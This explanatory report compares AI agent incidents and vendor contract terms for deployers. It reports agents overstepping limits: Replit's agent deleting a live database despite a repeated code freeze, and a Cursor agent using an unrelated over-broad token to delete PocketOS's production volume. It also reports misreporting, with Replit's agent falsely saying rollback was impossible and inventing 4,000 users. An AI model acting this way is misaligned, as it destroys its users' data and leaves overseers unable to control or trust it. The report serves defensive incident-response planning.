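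Salesloft also indicated at first that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. The software company Elastic received no notice that the theft had affected it, but investigated anyway because it used Drift. Its Salesforce system was untouched, but the company found that the Drift Email connection had exposed one email account. Elastic might have discovered the exposure much later if it had waited for a notice.

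### What Drift's customers could revoke alone

Any customer could have disconnected Drift at any time, but before August 20 customers had no reason to. Larsen and colleagues advise looking up every integration on Drift's settings page, then revoking or replacing the matching credentials in each connected application. Cloudflare disabled its Drift integration itself and began a forensic analysis, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

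Their logs may have contained a sign of the attack. Larsen and colleagues list the internet addresses that the attacker used, most of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A sales chatbot on a vendor's servers has no obvious reason to connect through Tor. The furniture retailer could have caught such a thief on the first day if it had been alerted whenever the agent's account connected to its order database from an unfamiliar network. The alert would have had to cover more than Tor, because the attacker also used ordinary cloud providers, including Amazon.

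Disconnecting Drift did not invalidate the secrets in the stolen records. Cloudflare searched the data stolen from it and found 104 tokens for its services. It saw no suspicious activity involving them but replaced them all. Cloudflare could replace the tokens because it had issued them, but it could only urge its customers to change any passwords for other companies' systems.

These secrets were in the text of support cases. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys, but some had included them when asking for technical help. A company that had never heard of Drift might therefore have had to change a password because one of its engineers once pasted it into a support request. The furniture retailer's delivery notes may also contain secrets, such as the entry codes to customers' buildings. The retailer can't change those codes after a theft, so it could only find the notes and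 warn the customers.

### Two months to reconnect

Cutting the connections took a day or less, but restoring them took much longer. Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift on August 28 and extended the block to all of Salesloft's products later that day. It later restored the others but not Drift, as Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Businesses that used only Salesloft's other products therefore temporarily lost their connection because of a theft through Drift.

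On September 7 Salesloft told affected customers that its staff would contact them to help reconcile their data before it switched syncing back on, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). Employees had presumably kept changing records in both Salesloft and Salesforce while the two were disconnected, so someone had to decide which version to keep. Pingoru's *Salesloft incident* (2025) shows that the incident stayed open on Salesloft's status page for 62 days, until October 29. Many customers probably reconnected well before then, since a company may leave an incident open until the last few have reconnected.

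Salesloft has since improved its logging, shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced staff privileges (Salesloft, 2025). Deployers can prepare more usefully by setting up a way to work without the agent for several weeks. If the furniture retailer's staff can look up orders and issue refunds by hand, they will be less tempted to reconnect the agent too early.

### Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's grant

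Drift's customers had at least chosen Drift as a company. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, suffered a break-in through an AI tool that one employee had connected to a work account. Vercel disclosed it on April 19, 2026. The accounts by Vercel (2026) and the security company Trend Micro give this sequence:

1. Around February 2026, a program called Lumma Stealer, which steals login details, infected Context.ai, the small company behind the tool.
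2. The attacker obtained the tokens that Context.ai held for its users' Google Workspace accounts.
3. Through this access, the attacker took over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
4. That account led to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to Vercel's internal systems.
5. The attacker read environment variables belonging to Vercel's customers.

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked, and Vercel advised customers to treat any password or key in an unmarked variable as exposed.

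The attack passed through Context.ai, Google, Vercel and Vercel's customers, and each could have cut off a different part of it. Context.ai could have revoked everyone's tokens, and an administrator at Vercel could have withdrawn the employee's grant. After the third step, withdrawing the grant would probably not have been enough, because the attacker already controlled the employee's account. Vercel then had to secure the account as well. After the fifth step, only Vercel's customers could replace their own secrets.

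Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects would not remove the risk, because the stolen secrets might still give access to the databases and other services that the projects had used. Customers had to replace the secrets before deleting the projects.

Vercel's first count of affected customers was too low, as Salesloft's had been. It notified a limited group, then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional accounts. The wider search also found a few customers with signs of a separate compromise that apparently had not started at Vercel. A vendor's early notice is therefore weak evidence that a customer is safe, and a deployer using an affected product has reason to keep investigating after receiving one.

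Vercel has not published the dates on which the attacker entered its systems, its staff noticed, or the access ended, so the times to detect and contain the attack cannot be calculated. About seven to eleven weeks passed between the infection at Context.ai and Vercel's announcement, but the attacker may have entered Vercel's systems at any point in that period. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 180 days after disclosing it. Those 180 days cover investigation and repairs, so they are a poor measure of how long the attacker had access.

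A business may not know that such a grant exists. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other Google Workspace administrators could look for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. The furniture retailer may have a careful list of its support agent's connectors but no record of an assistant that a manager tried once and connected to the company mailbox. If that assistant's vendor suffers a theft, the retailer will have to search its administration pages to find the grant.

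### Meta's support assistant: 44 days to notice

Meta ran its support assistant itself, on its own platform and for its own users, so it could turn the assistant off without asking a vendor. It did so on the day it discovered the abuse. By then, attackers had been using the assistant for more than six weeks.

The assistant, called High Touch Support, helped people who were locked out of Instagram and could email them a link to reset their password. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check that the email address a person gave was the one on file for the account. A stranger could therefore name someone else's account, give a new address and receive the link. After resetting the password, the stranger could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

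Meta says the assistant worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. If so, the attackers needed no prompt injection, and a model more resistant to it would not have helped. A few lines of ordinary software could have compared the two email addresses and refused the request if they differed. Several of the support agents that De Ceukelaire tested had a similar weakness.

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17, 2026, and its discovery to May 31, so detection took 44 days. It lists 20,225 people as affected. Meta describes its counts as upper bounds because some people who reset a password may have been the rightful owners. According to SecurityWeek, the accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora, and hackers sold some on criminal markets.

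At a steady rate, attackers would have taken about 460 accounts a day over the period, and discovery after a week would have limited the total to roughly 3,200. The real rate probably varied a great deal. Some attackers shared videos and instructions, so the daily number may have risen sharply near the end. If it did, early discovery would have protected even more accounts.

Under Meta's own rules, no reset links should have gone to addresses not on file. A program separate from the one with the bug could have counted such links daily and revealed the problem on the first day. The furniture retailer could similarly count each morning the refunds that went to a different card from the one that paid for the order.

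Besides switching off the assistant, Meta cancelled every outstanding reset link the same day. Links already sent would still have worked, much as an access token can stay valid after the agent that used it is shut down. To deal with attackers who had already logged in, Meta put all the potentially affected accounts behind a mandatory security check and told the users to reset their passwords. It reported on June 5 that it had secured the accounts, so attackers could have remained in some of them for up to five days after discovery.

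Meta could lock the attackers out of the accounts but could not undo the exposure of what they had already read. The accounts gave access to private messages, contact details and dates of birth. This Week in Security reports that attackers could also take over linked accounts. Meta gave June 19 as the date for notifying users, 19 days after the discovery. Until then, owners who had not noticed the takeover might not have known that a stranger had seen their messages.

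### Replit: the rollback that worked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr.

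The freeze existed only as text that the agent read, and SaaStr says Replit's platform offered no way to enforce it. The agent was also working on live data, because the test and live versions of the application shared a database. SaaStr had assumed that the test version used a separate one. Either an enforced freeze or a second database could have prevented the loss, even with the same agent.

When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's July 18 posts describing both events, with the deletion dated to the previous day. The recovery therefore took about a day at most, including time lost to the agent's false answer.

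Accounts differ slightly on how Lemkin recovered the data. Fortune (2025) describes a manual recovery, while Lemkin's post credits Replit's rollback feature. Both say the agent was wrong. SaaStr attributes the error partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. An agent that has just malfunctioned is a poor source of advice on repairing the damage, so a deployer needs written recovery instructions that a person can follow without the agent's help.

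LatestLY also reports that the agent had invented 4,000 users. After an incident like that, someone has to compare a sample of the rows in the restored database with another source, such as invoices or emails, because a row count would not show whether they are the right ones.

By July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan but not carry it out. Masad also said backups had been available all along.

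According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint returns the files, the test database and the agent's memory to their earlier state, but never changes the live database. Customers can restore the live database separately, by default to any second in the past seven days. Some plans let them extend that period to 28 days.

A seven-day restore window is enough for a deletion noticed the next morning. It would have been too short for the Drift theft, which took 12 days to detect, and even a 28-day window would not have reached the start of the abuse at Meta. A full restoration would also be a poor way to recover from a slow attack. Suppose the furniture retailer takes 300 orders a day and discovers after 12 days that a hijacked agent has been altering some of them. Restoring the database to its state before the attack would remove the false changes, but also the 3,600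 genuine orders placed since. The retailer would do better to compare the old data with the current data and correct the altered orders one by one.

Replit's product lets users view a database's history, but if someone changes the database's credentials, the history from before the change may no longer be viewable. Changing credentials is one of the first things a responder does after a theft. Shutting out the thief should still come first, but a business can keep a separate daily backup for the investigation.

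### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, three days to recover

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the following 30 hours in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

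The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It searched for another one and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted the database, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage volumes, the virtual disks that hold customers' data. The agent used it to delete the volume with the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared too.

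A single command did all the damage, so no one could have switched the agent off in time. Even a perfect automatic monitor would have had to act before the agent sent the request. The controls that could have helped were at Railway. Its website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface. With that delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon.

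Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments, and that there was no warning of how much this one allowed. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the design did not make the choice obvious and steered users towards the broadest token. Both may be partly right, because a token limited to one project could still have allowed deletion within it. They agree that the agent had found a token with far more access than its original purpose required.

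Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers were arriving to collect cars that the system no longer showed as reserved.

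Railway recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane, dated April 27, confirming the recovery, which therefore took about three days. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Early reports of a permanent loss were wrong, but PocketOS still had to work from old data on one of its busiest mornings.

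Much of the delay came from not knowing whether a usable copy existed. Railway's documentation recommends checking this in advance by restoring a backup into an empty database, comparing the row counts with the live one and checking some recent entries by hand. The business should then record how long the restoration took and how old the backup was. Crane's backup would have been three months old, which would surely have prompted a change before April.

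Crane published the agent's written explanation of the deletion as a confession. The explanation lists safety rules that the agent had broken, but the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question, so it is weaker evidence than Railway's record of the request. It does show that the agent had been given the rules as text and broke them anyway. Crane also recounts a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team reportedly admitted to a critical bug. A deployer should not rely on a typed instruction to disable an agent.

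### The times compared

In the table, time to detect starts at the first known harmful action. For the deletions, the table shows when the damage ended instead of a containment time, because nothing remained to contain.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to contain | Time to recover | Who held the switch | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 12 days | Less than a day for Salesforce; 8 days for email | Up to 62 days to restore Salesforce connections | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google; each customer for its own connections | The theft of customer records and the secrets in them |
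| Context.ai and Vercel | Not published | Not published | 180 days from disclosure to closing the incident | Context.ai for its tool; Vercel for the grant and the employee's accounts; customers for their secrets | The theft of customers' secrets |
| Meta's support assistant | 44 days | Same day for the assistant; up to 5 days for the accounts | Date of return to owners not published | Meta | Strangers' access to private messages |
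| Replit | A day at most | The deletion had already finished | About a day at most | Replit provided the rollback; Lemkin could use it | No lasting loss of data reported |
| PocketOS | Under 10 minutes | The deletion ended after 9 seconds | About 3 days | Railway | A weekend of disrupted car rentals |

In the two attacks with published dates, detection took longer than containment. Halving the time to detect the attack would have saved Meta three weeks, while halving the time to contain it would have saved a few hours for the assistant and perhaps a couple of days for the accounts. The furniture retailer's weekend theft also took longer to detect than to contain.

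In the deletion incidents, by contrast, better monitoring would have helped little, because a missing database is obvious within minutes. The outcome depended on whether a good copy existed and who could reach it. A deployer whose agent can both read and delete customer data therefore needs alerts for strange logins to catch quiet theft, as well as backups to recover from deletion.

"Same day" is also imprecise, because Meta has not published the hours at which it discovered the abuse and disabled the assistant. At the average rate of 460 accounts a day, a 12-hour gap would have affected another 230 accounts. Drift's 12 days would become months if measured from when the attacker first entered Salesloft's GitHub account.

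### What five publicised cases cannot show

Five incidents are too few to estimate an average response time, and the number of other incidents is unknown. The table probably omits quick successes, because a business that notices a hijack within an hour and revokes the token has little to announce. It probably also omits undiscovered thefts, which have the longest detection times. The cases in the table became public because hundreds of companies lost data, the law required a filing, or an angry customer with an audience publicized the incident.

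Most of the dates also come from companies with a reputation to protect. Meta had to give dates to the authorities, but Vercel's detailed bulletin left out the dates needed to judge its speed. Several of the organisations had more security staff than an ordinary deployer. Cloudflare was able to search its stolen data for tokens and replace 104 of them, while a furniture retailer, for example, might need outside help to read the logs.

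None of the five cases covers the situation a deployer most needs to plan for, in which a business finds that an attacker is controlling its rented agent through prompt injection, shuts the agent off itself and records how long it took to stop. Drift comes closest, but the attacker used stolen tokens and did not need the agent, and the vendor acted before most customers knew. These incidents therefore do not show how quickly the controls in vendors' documentation work.

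The recoveries may be unrepresentative too. Crane had a public thread that drew wide attention, and he could contact Railway's chief executive directly. Two other Railway customers posted on the company's support forum and did worse. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business had run a command that emptied its database, and asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the cases were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted the storage volume, which Railway's safeguards covered, whereas here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command.

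An agent with database access can run such a command as easily as a person can. Railway's new 48-hour delay on deleting volumes would not reverse the command, so the business would need its own backup of the data.

The other customer had deleted an entire project between May 7 and 10, 2026, including the product list and order history of a live business. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway employee apologised and said that the 48-hour window had closed and the project could not be recovered.

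## What vendor contracts promise during an incident

The Railway customer who deleted a project received an apology but no data. The contract largely determines whether a deployer can demand more from a vendor, such as an early warning, a copy of the logs or compensation. A small business can rarely negotiate its contract, so the published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are a reasonable guide to what it would get.

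Each company spreads its promises over several documents, including a main agreement that covers suspension, changes and liability, and a data processing addendum that covers personal data and security breaches. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's addendum took effect the same day, and the company's terms for individual products, including agents, date from November 13, 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms are dated June 17, 2025 (ConductAtlas), and its addendum February 24, 2025. Microsoft last revised its product terms on November 15, 2026, and lists a new edition of its addendum for the same month (Microsoft, 2026).

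In the table, "none stated" means the company's main terms contain no such promise. Another document or a private agreement may still contain one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | A security breach affecting personal data that OpenAI processes for the customer | A breach of Anthropic's own security affecting such data | A security breach affecting any customer data while Microsoft processes it |
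| How fast the notice must come | "Without undue delay" | Within 48 hours of becoming aware | "Without undue delay"; in practice, within 72 hours of declaring an incident |
| Hijack by prompt injection | Not mentioned; may count if personal data leaks | Not mentioned; probably doesn't count by itself | Not mentioned; may count if data leaks |
| Help with an investigation | Reasonable help in meeting legal duties | Reasonable cooperation with the customer's investigation | Microsoft investigates and limits the damage |
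| Access to logs | For administrators of some products | None stated | Through product features |
| Vendor's right to suspend | Legal duty, broken rules or a security emergency | Attack or risk, broken rules, legal duty, higher costs or a supplier's decision | Broken rules, and only as far as necessary |
| Customer's right to demand suspension | Only for some breaches of California privacy law | None stated | None stated |
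| Notice of changes | If an update materially reduces what the service can do | None stated for models | May make "commercially reasonable changes" |
| Credits for downtime | None stated | None stated | Service level agreements for many services |
| Cap on liability | Payments over the previous 12 months | Fees over the previous 12 months | Set in the customer's licensing agreement |

### Which contract covers the furniture retailer

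The furniture retailer cannot rely on any AI developer's terms directly, because it rents its agent from the software company. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* says that anyone who uses its Claude models through another company's platform comes under that platform's terms. If the software company built the agent on Claude, Anthropic owes the 48-hour notice to the software company, and the retailer gets whatever notice the software company has promised.

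The AI developer's terms still affect the retailer, because they limit what the software company can safely offer. If the software company promised to cover all its customers' losses but could recover at most a year's fees from the AI developer, it would have to pay the difference itself. It will therefore probably include a similar limit in its contract with the retailer.

A retailer that built its own agent would deal with the vendor directly but take on more responsibility. Microsoft holds customers responsible for the design, development and use of any agent they create with its AI services. If the retailer started from another company's template, separate terms would apply to the template, even though Microsoft had made it available. After a hijack, the retailer might then have to work out which company's product had failed.

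### When a hijack counts as a breach

Suppose an email with hidden instructions makes the retailer's agent issue 20 false refunds. The three companies' definitions of a breach all concern harm to data, and none mentions prompt injection. The retailer has lost money, but nobody has seen, changed or destroyed personal data, so the vendor probably doesn't have to report the incident.

If the agent also sends the attacker other customers' addresses, the contract's definition of a breach becomes important. OpenAI (2025) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" with certain effects on data that it or its suppliers process. The definition doesn't specify whose security must fail, so a customer could argue that a hijacked agent qualifies. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) covers only a breach of Anthropic's own security. Anthropic could reasonably reply that nobody broke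 into its systems and that the model processed the text it received. A customer might answer that a model that cannot reliably tell instructions from data is a security weakness, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it.

Microsoft's promise covers more kinds of data. The clause, quoted in The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief* (2026) from the April 2025 edition of the addendum, applies to customer data generally as well as personal data. A leaked list of supplier prices could therefore require Microsoft to notify customers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic under their addenda. OpenAI (2024) describes a response plan for any event that compromises its services or customers' data, but promises to tell customers only about personal data breaches.

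These definitions are a poor fit for a theft like the one at Salesloft. A stolen token is not obviously personal data, and the records the attacker copied with it were in Salesforce's systems, not Salesloft's. A vendor with a contract like OpenAI's or Anthropic's might argue that it didn't have to notify customers of the stolen tokens, even though that would have been the most useful notice. A deployer can avoid this argument by including a clause that requires notice of stolen credentials.

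Microsoft's addendum does not apply to Web IQ, a set of tools that let AI applications search the web, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update August 2026* (2026). The edition by Microsoft (2025) also excludes data on the customer's own premises or in another company's systems that the customer chose. The retailer's order database would therefore not be covered if Microsoft did not host it.

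Even a broad definition of an incident helps only if the vendor finds out about it. In a prompt injection, the agent's requests look ordinary to the vendor, so the retailer will often know first, when it sees refunds that don't match any returned furniture. The retailer then has the duty to report to the vendor. Anthropic requires a customer to report promptly if it believes its account has been compromised. OpenAI required the same for unauthorized access in the May 2025 edition of its services agreement.

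### When the clock starts

The event that starts a notification deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Anthropic's 48 hours begin when it becomes aware of a breach, while Microsoft says its 72 hours begin when it officially declares an incident. Before that declaration, someone on call has to assess the event and may pass it to a security team, which investigates. If the team believes that an outsider may have seen customer data, Microsoft begins preparing the customer notice during the investigation. The wait may therefore be short, but customers have no way to check how long it was.

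Microsoft also allows for cases in which a notice would put other customers at risk (Microsoft), much as vendors keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready.

OpenAI's contract promises notice "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. That could mean an hour or a week, depending on what OpenAI has to find out first, so a deployer cannot plan its own response around it. The law sets deadlines for some incidents, but mostly for reports to authorities and to the people whose data leaked.

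When a product has several vendors, the delays add up. Suppose thieves copy customers' addresses from the AI developer's servers. The developer finds out on Monday at nine and uses its full 48 hours, so the software company hears on Wednesday at nine. If the software company has promised the retailer notice within 72 hours, it can wait until Saturday at nine. The retailer's customers then go at least five days without knowing their addresses were stolen, even though both vendors met their deadlines.

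A delay in notice costs more when only the retailer can disable the stolen credential. Suppose the thieves instead take a static payment key from the software company and use it to collect $320 an hour in false refunds. Only the retailer can delete the key, so if the software company discovers the theft and waits 72 hours to tell the retailer, the retailer loses another $23,040 unless it notices the refunds itself. A four-hour deadline would limit that loss to $1,280. A 72-hour delay is realistic, since Salesloft took about three days to tell Cloudflare about the stolen tokens after revoking them.

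Contracts also define when a notice counts as given. Microsoft may give notice by email, in a service's administration portal or on a website, and the notice counts from the moment Microsoft makes it available. Under the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement, an email to the account's address counted as soon as OpenAI sent it. If that address belongs to someone who has left the retailer, the vendor has given notice even though nobody has read the warning. A shared mailbox that someone checks at weekends would fix this at almost no cost.

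### Help with the investigation, and the logs

Anthropic promises to investigate any breach of its own security and to tell the customer the likely consequences, the steps it is taking and, where it reasonably can, the approximate number of people and records affected. It also promises to cooperate with the customer's investigation. Microsoft's first notice describes the breach and its approximate effect on users and, if Microsoft is still investigating, explains what will happen next. These commitments are useful, but they apply only if the event counts as a breach. A retailer whose agent has been manipulated by a malicious email may have no contractual right to this help.

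In either case, the retailer would need logs to tell the false refunds from the real ones. None of the breach clauses promises logs, and "reasonable" cooperation could mean a spreadsheet of every tool call or a two-page summary. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) say administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to see logs and information about how people use it. They don't mention the same access for ChatGPT Business, so a deployer's access to evidence could depend on which plan it chose.

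An audit right doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI allows at most one audit a year, and only to check that it handles data as agreed. Anthropic also normally allows one audit in 12 months, though it accepts another if there are signs that it has not complied, and it does not charge the customer for its own costs when a breach prompts the audit. But the auditor and vendor must first agree on dates, scope and confidentiality, which takes far too long for a business that needs to know today which customers to warn.

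A customer that cancels its contract right after an incident can lose records it needs. Anthropic deletes a customer's data within 30 days of the end of the contract, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and efforts to combat harmful use. It will provide a copy if the customer asks within that time. OpenAI also deletes content within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing (ConductAtlas). A retailer that wants to leave its vendor after a hijack should disable the agent, request the records, and cancel only after receiving them.

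### Who may suspend whom

All three companies can cut off a customer, and Anthropic's grounds for doing so are the widest. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services or an attack on them, if the customer or its users break certain rules, or if serving the customer would become illegal or much more expensive. It may also suspend access if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

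OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to suspend access in a "Security Emergency", defined as use by the customer or its users that could reasonably create a security risk or certain other harms. A hijacked agent that sends phishing emails would seem to qualify. OpenAI promised to keep any suspension as narrow as reasonably possible. If one user caused the problem, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user and step in only if the customer didn't act promptly. When a customer breaks Microsoft's acceptable use policy, Microsoft similarly limits any suspension to what is reasonably necessary.

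A narrow suspension matters to the furniture retailer because the software company may run the agents of 200 shops through one account with the AI developer. If an attacker hijacks a florist's agent and the developer suspends the whole account, the retailer's agent stops too, and the retailer may not learn why for hours. The developer can more easily stop only the florist's agent if the software company gives each shop its own credentials.

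The florist may welcome the suspension, because it stops the agent when nobody at the shop is awake. But a vendor's right to suspend an agent does not oblige it to do so. Microsoft may run automated checks for misuse of its AI services, but it does not promise in its terms to stop a customer's agent when those checks find something. A deployer that relies on the vendor's monitoring is depending on a precaution the vendor can take for its own benefit.

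The main terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not let a customer call and require the vendor to stop an agent within a set time. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is in its data processing addendum, where it agrees to stop processing the affected personal data on written instruction if a customer reasonably believes the processing breaches California's privacy law. But OpenAI and the customer must first try in good faith to solve the problem together, so the clause does not help a customer who needs an agent stopped immediately.

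Customers can end Anthropic's contract at any time by giving notice, but this doesn't revoke the agent's tokens for anyone else's systems, so in practice the customer has to use the product's controls. Using those controls may also have some effect under the contract. OpenAI counts settings in its tools as part of the customer's instructions on personal data, and it can process that data only as instructed. If the retailer removed the agent's access to orders and the platform kept reading them, the retailer would have a stronger complaint than if it had only emailed to ask for help. It makes sense to do both and record the time of each.

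OpenAI also lets businesses offer their own agents inside ChatGPT. Either OpenAI or the business that created the agent can remove it at any time, for any reason and without notice (OpenAI). The business can therefore quickly withdraw the agent from customers, but the clause does not cover credentials or records.

### Changes to the model and to the terms

OpenAI must tell customers about a model update that materially reduces what a service can do. This clause may not cover an update followed by a malfunction such as the full refunds for late deliveries, because a model that refunds too generously has arguably lost no function. Where the clause applies, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave and must then give 30 days' notice (ConductAtlas), but has no right to keep the old version.

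Anthropic's commercial terms set no notice period for changing or retiring a model, and Microsoft's allow it to make commercially reasonable changes to its online services. The software company may therefore have less time to test a replacement than it would like. If the retailer wants a warning before its agent moves to a new model, it can ask the software company, which usually decides when to switch.

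The terms also change. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions of its rules on responsible AI use between May and November 2026, though it describes two as minor. An existing subscription keeps the terms that applied when the customer bought or renewed it, except for terms covering new features. Someone who looks up the rules during an incident could therefore be reading a version that doesn't bind either side. Customers can keep a record of their terms by saving a copy when they buy or renew.

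The list of companies that handle the data can also go out of date. In May 2026 Microsoft cut its notice of new AI subprocessors (outside companies that process customers' data for it) from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). A deployer that reviews its suppliers once a year could miss a new one and not recognize the company in a later breach notice.

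### Who pays for the false refunds

Customers of OpenAI's own agents are in a weak position to recover losses. They decide an agent's access and authority, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf (OpenAI). For payments, they must give suitable purchase guidance, watch their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider. A refund ordered by a hijacker may not count as done "on behalf" of the retailer, but the retailer would have to win that argument before recovering anything. The payment company is the more promising place to start.

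A cap limits what a vendor pays for breaking its contract. Suppose the furniture retailer rents its agent for $500 a month under a cap like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The weekend theft cost $13,120, but the retailer could recover at most $6,000, a year's fees. If it had rented the agent for only three months, the limit would be $1,500, although a new agent is no less likely to have a flaw.

The cap applies to the customer's total claim, so it can leave most of the losses uncovered when a break-in at the AI developer harms many businesses at once. Suppose the software company pays the developer $300,000 a year and serves 200 shops, each of which loses $10,000. The shops lose $2 million in total, but unless an exception applies, the developer owes the software company at most $300,000, or $1,500 per shop.

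Exclusions reduce the amount further. Anthropic does not pay for lost profits, revenue, goodwill or data, or for the cost of finding a substitute service. False refunds might count as a direct loss, but two weeks of extra staff or lost customers probably would not. OpenAI's May 2025 terms lifted the exclusion of indirect losses if OpenAI had failed to maintain its own security measures. A customer could then claim for more kinds of loss, but the cap still applied, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and a few other cases.

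The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's legal claims. OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims, but this is little use after a hijack. Customers also indemnify the vendors, which could be expensive. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, customers had to cover claims against OpenAI related to the applications they built on its models. If a shopper sued OpenAI because a support agent had leaked an address, the software company could end up paying OpenAI's lawyers. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to the text they submit, which would seem to include a malicious email that an agent passes to the model.

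Credits for downtime don't help much either. A service level agreement typically gives the customer a discount when a service is unavailable for too long, but an agent can issue false refunds all weekend without any downtime. The term "service credit" can also mislead, since OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) cover prepaid or promotional usage, not compensation. OpenAI accepts no liability for features it labels as beta, so a deployer should check for that label before giving an agent access to its payments.

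### The vendors' reasons

These terms favour vendors partly because vendors wrote them, and partly because a vendor serves many customers from the same systems, so one break-in can harm all of them in the same week. If Salesloft had promised full compensation to each of the 700 organisations affected by the Drift theft, it might not have survived to help them reconnect. A liability cap also keeps the price of a $500 agent near $500, because without one the vendor would have to charge every customer for the possible losses of the most careless.

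The vendor also doesn't know what a customer has connected to the agent. The same support agent might issue refunds of up to $100 at a furniture shop and $10,000 at a jeweller's. The customer chose that limit, and only the customer can judge whether a bookkeeper should approve large amounts, so it is reasonable for the jeweller to carry more of that risk than the vendor.

Uniform terms also save time. A security team that has to follow 700 different rules on whom to call and what to tell them will have less time to stop the attacker in the first hours of a breach.

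The vendors' arguments justify limiting compensation much better than they justify withholding information. A software company can tell a token's owner that it has been stolen without knowing what the token opens. The limit on the jeweller's refund is no reason to leave the jeweller guessing what its agent read on Saturday. The vendor may be the only one with those records, and sharing them would cost little compared with the loss it could prevent. Standard contracts could promise fast notice of stolen credentials and a copy of the agent's logs without making vendors insure their customers.

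### What a buyer can change

Large customers can get different terms. In a 2024 version of its terms for US government buyers, OpenAI agreed that later material changes to its policies would apply only if the customer accepted them, including by using new services. Ordinary businesses had a more limited way to get different terms. Under the May 2025 edition of the services agreement, the order form took priority over OpenAI's other documents in a conflict, so a promise in a signed order form could override the standard terms. Such deals are usually confidential, so public documents can't show how many customers have faster notice or a higher cap, or what they paid for it.

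Published terms are easier to compare, and commercial trackers have begun comparing them on a large scale. ConductAtlas published an analysis of 872 provisions from eight AI platforms in June 2026. But it uses a model to write its online summaries of OpenAI's agreement and publishes them without human review, so the clauses it quotes are better evidence than its interpretations. A count of clauses also cannot show whether vendors keep their promises during an incident.

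The furniture retailer has little influence over an AI developer but may have some over a software company that wants its business. It is more likely to succeed with requests that cost the software company little:

- **Notice of stolen credentials.** The software company calls a named person within four hours of discovering that someone may have taken a token or key, even if no personal data has leaked.
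- **A stop on request.** A member of its staff can disable the agent within 15 minutes of a call, at any hour, and cancels the agent's unfinished tasks.
- **Records.** It preserves the agent's logs and memory as soon as the retailer reports a suspected hijack, and provides a copy within a day.
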